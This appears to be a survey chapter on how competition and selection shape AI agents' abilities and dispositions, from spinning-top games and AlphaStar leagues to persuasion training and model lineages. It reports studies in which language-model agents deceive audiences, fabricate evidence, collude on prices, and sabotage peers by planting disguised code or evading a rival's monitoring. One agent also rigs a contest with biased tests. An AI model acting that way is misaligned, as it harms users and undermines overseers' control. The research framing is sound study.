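In a purely transitive game, an opponent's adaptation makes no difference to selection. The opponent's rating is a constant subtracted from the learner's, so whatever helps the learner most against one opponent helps it most against all. Chess is close to purely transitive, except that a much weaker opponent provides almost no training signal. Self-play solves that problem, but it relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats every opponent its predecessor could beat.

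The disc game shows what happens when that assumption fails. Each agent is a point in a disc, and an agent at (v₁, v₂) beats one at (w₁, w₂) by v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. For example, an agent at (1, 0) beats one at (0, 1) by 1. Every agent does best against the one a quarter turn anticlockwise from it, so a learner that trains against its own latest version keeps moving clockwise. Each new version beats the last, but the learner eventually loses to its original self. It beats the original by 1 after a quarter turn around the edge, draws after half a turn, and loses by 1 after three quarters of a turn.

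Most games that people play combine differences in skill with cycles of strategies that beat one another. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) compare this structure to a spinning top, whose height represents skill and whose width represents how many strategies of similar skill form such cycles. The top is widest at middling skill. It is narrow at the bottom, where agents lose to nearly everyone, and narrow again at the top, where style matters less among the strongest players.

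The cycles in the middle can be enormous, and Go allows one of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In a long game, players can use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged list. The list can contain any pattern of results, including one huge cycle. People would hardly ever play this way, but the proof shows that a learning algorithm could move through a huge number of strategies without improving.

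Czarnecki and colleagues also sampled about 1,000 agents for each of a range of real games. They started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with an agent that beat the current population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles. Populations above a critical size, which differed between games, reached the strongest agent in almost every experiment. In the disc game, no population was large enough. Their samples came from search programs rather than people, but *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same spinning-top shape in records of online human games.

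### Training against the past

The usual remedy for cycling is therefore to keep old opponents. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a general procedure called policy-space response oracles:

1. Start with one strategy for each player, such as moving at random.
2. Play all the strategies found so far against one another and record the results in a table.
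3. Use the table to decide how often each strategy should appear as an opponent.
4. Train a new strategy against that mixture, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Several older methods are special cases of this procedure, depending on the choice in step 3. If only the latest opponent counts, the procedure becomes a form of self-play. If all past opponents count equally, it becomes fictitious play, which dates from 1951. Step 3 can also use a Nash equilibrium of the table. Because the table grows quickly (three players with ten strategies each already require 1,000 entries), Lanctot and colleagues also developed an approximate version that doesn't store it.

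Balduzzi and colleagues compared several of these methods on two games with strong cycles, in which players divide a limited budget between several contests. With the same amount of training, their own variant did best and self-play, judged by its final agent, did worst. Their variant trains each useful agent only against opponents that it already beats or draws with, which helps keep the population varied. Training rock to do better against paper would make it more like scissors, whereas training it against scissors makes it a better rock. The method can also fail by producing many specialists, each with tricks that work against only one opponent.

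AlphaStar applied similar ideas on a much larger scale. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained a league of 12 agents for 44 days, regularly saving frozen copies as extra opponents, until the league contained almost 900 players. Three main agents were trained to beat every player in the league, three main exploiters to find weaknesses in the main agents only, and six league exploiters to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. The researchers periodically reset the exploiters to their starting parameters, which came from imitating human players, so that they would find new ways to attack.

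Main agents played about a third of their games against current main agents and half against past players, with harder opponents chosen more often. In its simplest form, this rule makes the chance of choosing a past player proportional to the main agent's loss rate against it. If the agent beats three past players 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, it never meets the first, meets the second in 29% of these games and meets the third in 71%. Main agents played their remaining games against opponents they had forgotten how to beat or strong past exploiters. When exploiters were losing badly, their opponents were instead weighted by the exploiter's win rate times its loss rate, which favours evenly matched opponents.

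In a simplified version of the game, an agent trained only by self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of an agent that also played past opponents. But against the past version that beat it most often, it won an average of 46% of games, compared with 71% for the other agent. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. In the full league, the hardest players to exploit at any time were mostly recent ones, which suggests that training didn't cycle. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later improved the exploiters by giving them specific goals.

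These remedies work by keeping some opponents fixed, which matters for Hammond and colleagues' hypothesis. An AlphaStar agent faced new problems from adaptive opponents and could lose to frozen ones if it forgot how to handle old problems.

### When one side gets too far ahead

Cycling at least keeps selection going. If one population becomes so strong that it wins every contest, fitness no longer varies within either population, and selection stops. Computer scientists call this disengagement.

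Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing*, used a simple game to study disengagement, in which one population wins every contest and selection stops. The hosts and the parasites were each a population of 25 strings of 100 binary digits, all zeros at first. In each contest, the string with more ones won. Mutations were biased towards ones in the parasites but not in the hosts, so parasites improved more easily. In a typical run, the populations disengaged for about 250 generations and lost much of their earlier progress, drifting back towards the levels that mutation alone would produce, roughly 75 ones for parasites and 50 for hosts. Selection resumed only when a chance mutation closed the gap.

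Their remedy was to stop rewarding parasites for winning as often as possible. A parasite's fitness became:

2x/λ − x²/λ²

Here x is a parasite's number of wins divided by the best parasite's, and λ sets how aggressive parasites should be. At λ = 1, the best parasite is the fittest. At λ = 0.75, a parasite that wins three quarters as often as the best one has the highest fitness, 1, while the best parasite has a fitness of 0.89. In the same typical run, switching λ to 0.75 just before the long disengagement prevented it. When parasites were moderate from the start, both populations reached a higher level than either would have alone. If λ was too low, the populations stayed engaged but reached only mediocre solutions.

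This setting needs tuning because the right value depends on how unequal the two sides are. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge's method avoids tuning. Whenever the gap grows, it replaces some of the leading population's best members with that population's worst, and some of the trailing population's worst members with that population's best. They also note that Pagie and Mitchell gave test strings the most credit when programs got them wrong half the time. The task-setter's reward in Absolute Zero is a similar safeguard.

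Two populations can disengage when one evolves faster than the other, as well as when one is stronger. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) lists this mismatch in speed as a common cause of disengagement, and lists having the two sides take turns evolving as one way to prevent it.

In living populations, one side may also stop responding while it is still under pressure. In *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022) grew bacteria for 12 days with one or both of two closely related viruses. Against one virus, bacterial resistance and viral infectivity both increased. Against both, the bacteria quickly became resistant and then stopped improving, probably because no single mutation protected well against both viruses, while the viruses kept getting better at infecting them. By contrast, Betts and colleagues had found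 that bacteria evolved faster against a more diverse set of viruses. Diverse opponents can strengthen selection, but the learner benefits only if it can produce variants that cope with them.

### Rivals that stop competing

In the failures described so far, each side is still trying to win. Rivals that meet repeatedly may instead learn to stop competing. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two sellers, cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means undercutting the rival, which stops being profitable once the rival retaliates. The conditional cooperation that helps two agents trust each other can therefore also help two sellers overcharge their customers.

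In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning agents set prices in a simulated market. The agents remembered only recent prices, couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. Yet two of them typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The agents took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so it is unclear whether it could happen in a real market.

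Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices high in real markets too. In the working paper *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from abrupt changes in their pricing. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins didn't change when only one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 28%, though only after about a year, as one would expect if the algorithms had to learn. Stations without local competitors saw no increase, so the software wasn't simply better at judging what customers would pay. But the researchers couldn't inspect the software, so they couldn't show that it punished price cuts as the simulated agents did.

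Selection continues in these markets, but it favours keeping prices high. Neither seller loses customers to a cheaper rival, so neither is under pressure to become more efficient. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studied a remedy in which an online marketplace shows shoppers more of the products whose sellers cut prices. In simulations with Q-learning agents, simple versions of this rule didn't always break up the collusion. Rules that took past prices into account and treated sellers unequally worked better.

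### Agreeing on the wrong answer

A language model that sets tasks and another that solves them can weaken the selection pressure on each other without either gaining a strategic advantage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *False Frontiers*, where they studied Dr. Zero, a system for training models to search for information. A proposer reads a document and writes a question with an answer. The solver then tries to answer the question five times without seeing the document. The proposer receives a reward of 1 if exactly one attempt matches its answer, 0.25 if four do, and nothing if none or all do.

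Suppose the document gives a date as 1932 but the proposer writes 1923. At first the solver is unlikely to give that answer, so the proposer gets no reward. But if the solver has already learned the wrong date from an earlier question on the same document, some of its attempts will match and the proposer will be rewarded for its mistake. Chen and colleagues call this co-cheating, though they stress that the term doesn't imply an intention to cooperate.

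GPT-6 Astra checked saved answers against the original documents to measure how often the solver and proposer agreed on a wrong answer. The results did not influence training. The rate was less than 0.5% in the first round. By the third round, it was 6.1% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 8.8% for one with 9 billion. Harder questions could have led to more errors, but they would not explain why the solver and proposer agreed on the same errors more often.

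They tried two remedies. In the first, the model answered each question six more times, three with the document and three without, and the system kept the question only if the two majority answers matched. The second, CrossFit, divided the documents into two groups and trained an extra solver on each, while the main solver still trained on both. The reward for a question about one group came from the extra solver trained on the other group, which had never learned the proposer's mistakes about the documents in question.

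| Training | False agreement (4B / 9B) | Average search score (4B / 9B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.4 / 40.9 |
| Standard loop | 6.1% / 8.8% | 40.0 / 42.8 |
| Extra checking | 5.7% / 7.2% | 40.7 / 43.6 |
| CrossFit | 3.0% / 3.7% | 48.8 / 51.2 |

Adding a separate solver did not help much when it had trained on the same documents. False agreement was then 6.4% and 8.7%, about the same as in the standard loop. The improvement in search scores is surprisingly large for a fall of three to five percentage points in false agreement. This may be partly because the proposer's answers also became more accurate, rising from 74.7% to 81.9% correct for the smaller model and from 73.7% to 85.1% for the larger one.

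A single model that judges its own work has a related problem. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) trained models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The same model solved the puzzles and judged the solutions. The training puzzles had two or three characters, and the test puzzles had up to eight.

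Gemma 3 4B initially solved 31.0% of the test puzzles. One round of self-marking raised this to 40.7%, and the best self-marking method, which moved from easy puzzles to hard ones, raised it to 44.8%. Training with the true answers raised it to 53.3%. More rounds of self-marking didn't close the gap. After one self-marked round, a second raised accuracy to 43.3% at best, while a second round with true answers raised it to 53.2%. On the hardest puzzles, which had six to eight characters, the model scored 20.3% after a second self-marked round and 30.2% after a second round with true answers.

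The gap between self-marking and using true answers depends on how well the model can judge. A model with one billion parameters gained almost nothing from self-marking, while one with 12 billion reached 52.8% when it could revise its solutions after feedback, close to the 53.6% it achieved with true answers. The experiment shows that feedback from inside a closed loop can be a poor substitute for true answers, but it provides little evidence about competition because the same model produced and marked the solutions.

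### Letting the evaluator evolve

A fixed evaluator can't gradually come to agree with the agents it scores, but they may become too capable for it to judge or learn to exploit its mistakes. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is meant to let the evaluator improve while keeping its judgments accurate. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that doing so would help. In practice, such systems edit their own code and keep the versions that score well.

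*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) divides the search into periods. Within each period, a frozen evaluator scores every agent while new evaluators develop. At the end of the period, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on a separate set of examples with known answers, such as real decisions to accept or reject a paper. After a replacement, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator, because the two evaluators may have different standards.

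On DeepSWE, a test of programming ability, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of tasks it hadn't seen during the search. An agent from a similar search with fixed evaluation solved 75.0%, and GPT-6 Astra, the model underlying both, solved 68.8% without either search. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the evaluator, because the search with adaptive evaluation also had a code reviewer, while the fixed one relied on the benchmark's tests. A reviewer that never changed might have provided some of the benefit.

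Known answers limit how far an evaluator can improve, so Iacob and colleagues added adversarial pressure. When a reviewer of scientific papers was replaced, its successors earned credit for rejecting AI-written papers that it had accepted. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with papers by people and by AI. The method also selects against the specific reviewing mistakes that the writing agents had exploited.

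### Weaknesses that no opponent exploits

Even when opponents are evenly matched, remember their past and compete honestly, selection acts only on behavior in the situations they bring about. If a flaw matters in only one game in a million but always loses that game, fixing it would raise the average win rate by one millionth, so training puts almost no pressure on the agent to fix it. Self-play is especially likely to leave such flaws in place, because an agent that doesn't understand a position won't know how to exploit an opponent's misunderstanding of it either.

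Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* using KataGo, a leading Go program that had become far stronger than any human through self-play. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It steered the games towards unusual arrangements of stones that KataGo misjudged, but otherwise played so poorly that amateurs could beat it. A strong amateur then learned the method and used it to defeat top programs without a computer's help.

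The amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. The spinning top model implies that such cycles may become rarer as players approach perfect play, but a superhuman program can still be far enough from perfect to lose to a weak specialist. The experiment also goes against the usual argument for adaptive opponents. KataGo kept the flaw through millions of games against an opponent that improved at the same rate, and an adversary found it by training against a fixed version of KataGo.

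*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on positions that contained the known weakness, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Some of these protected against the original attack, but newly trained adversaries still beat all three. Repeated adversarial training is an arms race that should remove weaknesses, but each round mostly taught the program to resist the particular attacks it had met.

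Developers of language models face the same difficulty when they train one model to provoke harmful answers and another to refuse. Zong and colleagues describe several attempts to broaden the pressure. One trains the defender against a varied population of attackers so that it doesn't adapt to a single style. Another replays old failures to prevent forgetting. A third makes attacks stop working once the attacker has found them, so the attacker has to look for new ones.

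## Which dispositions competition selects for

Competition can change an agent's dispositions as well as its abilities. A disposition is a lasting tendency in how an agent pursues its goals, such as honesty or aggression. For example, two sales agents may be equally able to deceive a customer, while only one tends to do it. Competition could favour either agent, depending on how designers calculate the reward and whether customers can discover a lie.

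### When harming a rival pays

Suppose an agent can sabotage a rival at a cost of c points to itself, and the rival loses h points. If the agent's reward is simply its own score, sabotage costs it c and gains it nothing. But if its reward is its score minus the average score of its N − 1 rivals, sabotage also lowers that average by h/(N − 1). The agent therefore gains when:

h/(N − 1) > c

With c = 1 and h = 3, the results are:

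| Number of rivals | Fall in the rivals' average | Change in the agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

When a saboteur attacks one of ten rivals, it alone gives up points to do so, but the other nine each gain 0.4 points relative to the average of their own rivals. A larger group offers no such protection against an attack that harms every rival at once, such as crashing a shared server. If each rival loses 3 points, their average falls by 3 however many there are.

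Biologists call an animal's behaviour spiteful if it harms both the animal and its victim. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, point out that the standard replicator equation rules out spite because it assumes a population so large that harming one rival doesn't change average fitness. Their modified equation, in which selection depends on local outcomes, allows spite to evolve.

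*Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the idea of evolutionary stability to small populations. In such populations, a strategy can be stable even if everyone would earn more by abandoning it, as long as a newcomer that tries a different strategy earns no more than the agents already there. In effect, the agents play a zero-sum game in which each one's payoff is its lead over the average, so an agent can benefit from harming others. This incentive weakens as the population grows. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) models strong selection among players who bargain over a sum of money. In this model, spite is less common among 100 players than among 10 or 20.

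In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) derive the same inequality but argue that such harm is selfish rather than spiteful. In a population of fixed size, every offspring a rival loses leaves room for another, and the attacker's offspring take some of that room. Their example is an animal that seizes more land than it needs. Selection favours a territory size inversely proportional to population size, so it is ten times as large among 10 animals as among 100. Patel and colleagues argue that true spite can evolve only if animals direct the harm at those less related to them, so that their relatives benefit. The AI equivalent might be an agent that attacks rivals but spares copies of itself.

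### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win over an audience also makes them less honest. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful.

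Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities. For each product, candidate or article, the model in training wrote two drafts. The audience members wrote down what they thought of both and chose one. El and Zou then used these responses in two ways:

- Rejection fine-tuning discards the less popular draft and trains the model to produce the winning one, along with the reasoning that led to it.
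- Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the drafts.

The trained models were tested on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o was used to check their output for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
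|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misleading pitches | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist campaign rhetoric also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% of statements for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became more common too, but stayed below 2%. Of the ten combinations of model and harm, only Llama's disinformation on social media decreased, under both training methods.

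Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's win rate in sales by 6.3 percentage points and its share of misleading pitches by 5.7%. Text feedback raised the win rate by 5.9 points and the share of misleading pitches by 14.0%, or about three extra misleading pitches per thousand. The best-known result, that 6.3% more sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, combines figures from these two training runs. The summary's election figures also mix runs. Its social media figures, a 7.5-point gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, both come from Qwen trained with text feedback.

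Deception doesn't seem to explain all the gains. Qwen's misleading pitches increased by about 40% with text feedback, but its sales barely changed. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation.

The simulated audience was a reasonable guide to what people like, at least in sales. When El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation. The harms depended more on who was in the simulated audience than the win rates did. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated audience members defined by traits such as age, education and income instead of biographies, win rates rose about as much as before or more. Misleading pitches increased by 18% on average and populism by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement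 of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%.

Both models are also very small by current standards. A larger model might find more honest ways to persuade, or tell lies that are harder to detect, and the experiment can't show which.

### Competition or approval?

No rival adapts in El and Zou's experiment, although they present their results as an effect of competition. The two drafts come from the same model, and neither can influence the other. Training reinforces whatever the audience prefers, so a model that wrote one draft at a time for an audience to rate would be under much the same pressure.

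In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with no rival. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims the prosecutor made up.

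After 100 training steps, the prosecutors used over 25% more kinds of misaligned strategy per game, such as misrepresenting evidence or pressuring the juror. They also invented more than four times as much evidence. With a juror who began at a 10% belief in guilt, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. The prosecutors also became much more persuasive. The smaller one raised this juror's belief by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points afterwards.

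Honest logical arguments were associated with larger changes in belief, as were misrepresentation and coercion, and the reward didn't depend on which method a model used. Some of the fabrication was also unintentional. As training continued, the models got worse at recognising that their own invented claims were false, even when the researchers asked about them outside the trial.

These results suggest that optimising for approval is enough to select for dishonesty, though a rival could add to the pressure. The smaller prosecutor ended up using false information in 73% of games against a juror who started out neutral, and in nearly all games against the sceptical one. A strong competitor might likewise make an audience harder to win over, and so make honest persuasion less likely to succeed, but Wei and colleagues didn't test this.

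*Evolving Deception* (2026) studies contests between agents. Agents that evolved only to win drifted towards deception. When the researchers guided evolution towards honesty, agents could still win, but they needed more forceful rhetoric, and their methods transferred less well to other contests. This is evidence that contests can select for deception, but it doesn't show that they do so more strongly than a single sceptical listener would.

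Cooperation doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that teams of agents in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. The team members shared a goal, so rivalry between them can't explain the difference.

### Conflict without selection

Agents can also start working against one another without any training in between. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model worked on the same codebase for four hours. Each had to rewrite a program in a different language, and none knew about the others at the start. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

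With every model, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to pass off its own program as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone.

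How the conflicts ended depended on the model. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended when one agent locked the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. Some Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments. The agent using Rust privately looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

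More capable models weren't consistently gentler. Mythos-class agents often locked the other agents out before negotiating with them, and Anthropic concludes that an agent that is good at carrying out a task isn't necessarily good at coordinating.

The experiment shows how existing models behave in a conflict, but it doesn't show selection, because nobody retrained, copied or discarded an agent based on its behavior. The differences between models must have arisen earlier, and the experiment doesn't show which part of their development produced them.

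Selection among copies of a single model may be limited because the copies tend to behave alike. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a code branch. By the Price equation, selection has little effect when agents vary so little.

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) likewise studies behaviour under pressure with a model that never changes. The title refers to a 1908 psychological law that performance is best under moderate stress. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gathered food on a grid, and could trade with or attack one another. Each agent had to consume a fixed amount of food every turn or die. The agents made 11 or 12 trades when this amount was 2 units, 29 when it was 5, and only 8 when it was 7.

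Total trades fell in the harshest game mostly because the agents died quickly. That game lasted 20 turns instead of 60, and its agents made 0.40 trades per turn, compared with 0.48 at the peak and about 0.19 in the mildest games. For most settings, Pasichnyk ran only one game. In a separate game where agents competed to reproduce rather than to survive, they never attacked one another, but that game also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and different rules.

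In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), language models competed in debates. Increasing the number of debaters from 4 to 10 did not significantly change how competitively they behaved, but a fair judge made them less competitive. The group-size result is compatible with the calculation of when sabotage is advantageous, because the calculation predicts what selection would favour over time, and off-the-shelf models may not respond to the incentive at all.

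### Pressure to cheat and rewards for restraint

The behaviour that pressure provokes may not help an agent win. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten language models chose internet memes to post in online communities and earned points when people liked them. Some memes were hateful, false or encouraged harm. In one version, the researchers told the agents they had to reach a target to stay in the game.

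Under pressure, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1's share of harmful choices rose from 39% to 61%. Its reasoning mentioned a risk or harm every time it chose a harmful meme without the pressure, but only 43% of the time under pressure.

Yet six of the ten models earned a lower return under pressure than without it. When models competed in tournaments, those that behaved more ethically finished higher overall. If developers had kept the winners, they would have selected for more ethical models, even though the threat of elimination encouraged unethical behaviour.

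The simulation's design largely determined this result. Harmful memes usually had the highest potential score, but moderators removed 30% of them. With weaker moderation, harmful agents might have won. Removals did little to change the agents' behaviour during the game, since agents continued to choose harmful memes at a high rate after losing one.

### When honesty pays

A seller that hopes for repeat business has more to lose from a lie. Suppose it earns 1 from each honest sale and can gain an extra 3 by lying once. After each sale, there is a probability w that the customer will want to buy again, and a customer who discovers the lie never comes back. If d is the probability of discovery, lying pays only when:

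3 > d × w/(1 − w)

The fraction w/(1 − w) is the average number of future sales. If w is 0.9, the seller can expect nine more sales, so lying pays only if the customer discovers fewer than one lie in three. If w is 0.5, the seller can expect only one more, and lying pays even if the customer always finds out.

El and Zou's simulated customers had neither protection. They saw the two sales pitches but not the original product description, and they never dealt with the seller again. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might penalise fabrications and so reduce the harm.

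In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied repeated interactions among 13 language models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and could email one another. Of 2,583 emails, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts at collusion. An agent that had recently received such an email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back.

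The odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10% every 30 days, although Li and colleagues had expected dishonesty to increase towards the end of the year, when agents had less future business to protect. Individual agents also became more honest, so the bankruptcy of dishonest businesses can't fully explain the trend. Repeated dealing may have discouraged dishonesty, but the agents may also have tested one another early on and then settled into a routine.

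Many of the false claims may have been careless. The agents made 137 false statements about payments that they could have checked in their bank records. Only 15% of the misaligned emails with available reasoning showed an explicit intention to mislead, collude or threaten. Agents also showed no clear sign of sparing competitors from the same developer, although the biological theory of true spite might suggest that they would. GPT-5.6 Terra's classifications of the emails showed that agents were more likely to mistreat those competitors than others, while classifications by two other models showed no clear difference.

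When agents can choose their partners, competition can favor honesty more strongly, because a dishonest agent may lose customers it has never met once its reputation spreads. But reputation doesn't work automatically. In the donor game, for example, donations by the GPT-4o agents fell. Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose", and many AI agents have no lasting identity, so a bad record may not follow them.

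Partner choice can also favour harmful behaviour. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021) shows that spite can evolve when the network of who interacts with whom changes along with behaviour. Agents that are reliable partners to each other may still harm outsiders, as when pricing algorithms keep prices high for customers.

### Training for cooperation

The simplest way to remove the incentive for sabotage is to reward agents for their own results instead of their lead over others. An agent that gives up 1 point to lower a rival's score by 3 is then 1 point worse off. But the incentive returns if the developer later ranks the agents and keeps only the best, because survival then depends on relative performance. The incentive also remains when agents compete for a limited resource, such as customers, and sabotage lets the attacker take the victim's share.

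GRPO also rewards a model's attempts relative to one another. This creates no incentive for sabotage if each attempt runs in a separate copy of the task, since one attempt can't affect another, but it could if several attempts shared one environment.

A researcher could easily test the sabotage calculation by training identical agents on the same game with absolute and relative rewards, against one, three and ten rivals. If sabotage lowers the agent's own score by 1 and one rival's score by 3, it should spread only under the relative reward and only when there is one rival.

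Training with a variety of partners can also help, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Weis and colleagues. But cooperation learned in one setting may not carry over to another, as the Avalon-M1 agents showed in the stag hunt. Developers therefore need to test agents with partners and situations they didn't meet in training.

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to make their simulated prosecutors more honest. Explaining which strategies were acceptable and training on examples of honest persuasion both helped at first, but much of the benefit disappeared once training again rewarded only the change in the juror's belief. The models' reasoning sometimes identified a strategy as forbidden just before they used it.

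Deducting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy worked better, on a scale where moving a juror from certain innocence to certain guilt earned 1. Over 200 training steps, this penalty reduced such strategies per game by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. Starting from honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini increased the reductions to 72% and 61%. The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion of the facts, and it limited how persuasive the models became. The same model identified misaligned strategies during training and in the final test, so some of the improvement may come from wording it failed to flag.

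Wei and colleagues also trained the prosecutors to recognise fabricated evidence. The prosecutors became almost perfect at it but still used misaligned strategies about as often as before.

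## Selection among deployed agents by users, developers and markets

After a company releases an agent, people's choices still affect which behaviours last. Users switch to a rival, businesses rewrite the agent's instructions, and developers withdraw a version or build the next one from it. This selection acts on whole agents over weeks or months, whereas training makes many small changes to a single model.

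### The conditions for natural selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin named three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ, later individuals must resemble those they derive from, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI agents will meet all three.

Heredity is the easiest to establish. Anyone with a model's weights (its parameters) can copy them exactly, and can also copy an agent's prompt, tools and stored memories. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further, preserves most of its existing abilities. Distillation trains a new model on an older one's output, so it passes on behaviour without copying any weights. Hendrycks points out that natural selection needs only resemblance between generations, which can come from imitation as well as reproduction.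 According to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), the public repository Hugging Face passed three million models by 2026, most of them fine-tuned, distilled or merged from a few originals.

A company that runs ten thousand identical copies of an agent creates no variation for selection to act on until the copies acquire different prompts, memories or training. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes that work on AI self-replication has so far meant copying weights. Most variation among deployed agents comes from people who adapt them to different jobs.

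Models also differ greatly in how many descendants they leave. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of IBM's Granite models had 18 direct descendants. Only two of those had descendants of their own, yet the whole family grew to 147 models.

Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If mutations were random, siblings would resemble their parent more, because each would drift in its own direction. The descendants must therefore have changed in similar ways. They tended to support fewer languages, drift towards English and have descriptions about half as long as their parents'. Their licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms.

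Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure from the market or developers' habits explains these trends. In Price equation terms, though, much of the change may be transmission rather than selection. If everyone who fine-tunes a model uses software that automatically writes a short description, descriptions will get shorter even if models with short descriptions have no more descendants than others. The study compared the models' published descriptions and labels, not their weights or behaviour.

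*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats only whole models and their lineages as evolving. It classifies gradient descent as the development of an individual, much as Hammond and colleagues liken it to an organism's growth. Either way, choosing among finished models counts as selection.

### Inheriting what an agent has learned

Deployed agents can pass on what they learn at work. If an agent discovers how a company's accounting system behaves and saves the procedure to a file, every later agent that receives the file starts with that knowledge. Biologists call this kind of inheritance, in which acquired traits are passed on, Lamarckian.

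Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compared three ways for a population to adapt after its environment changes:

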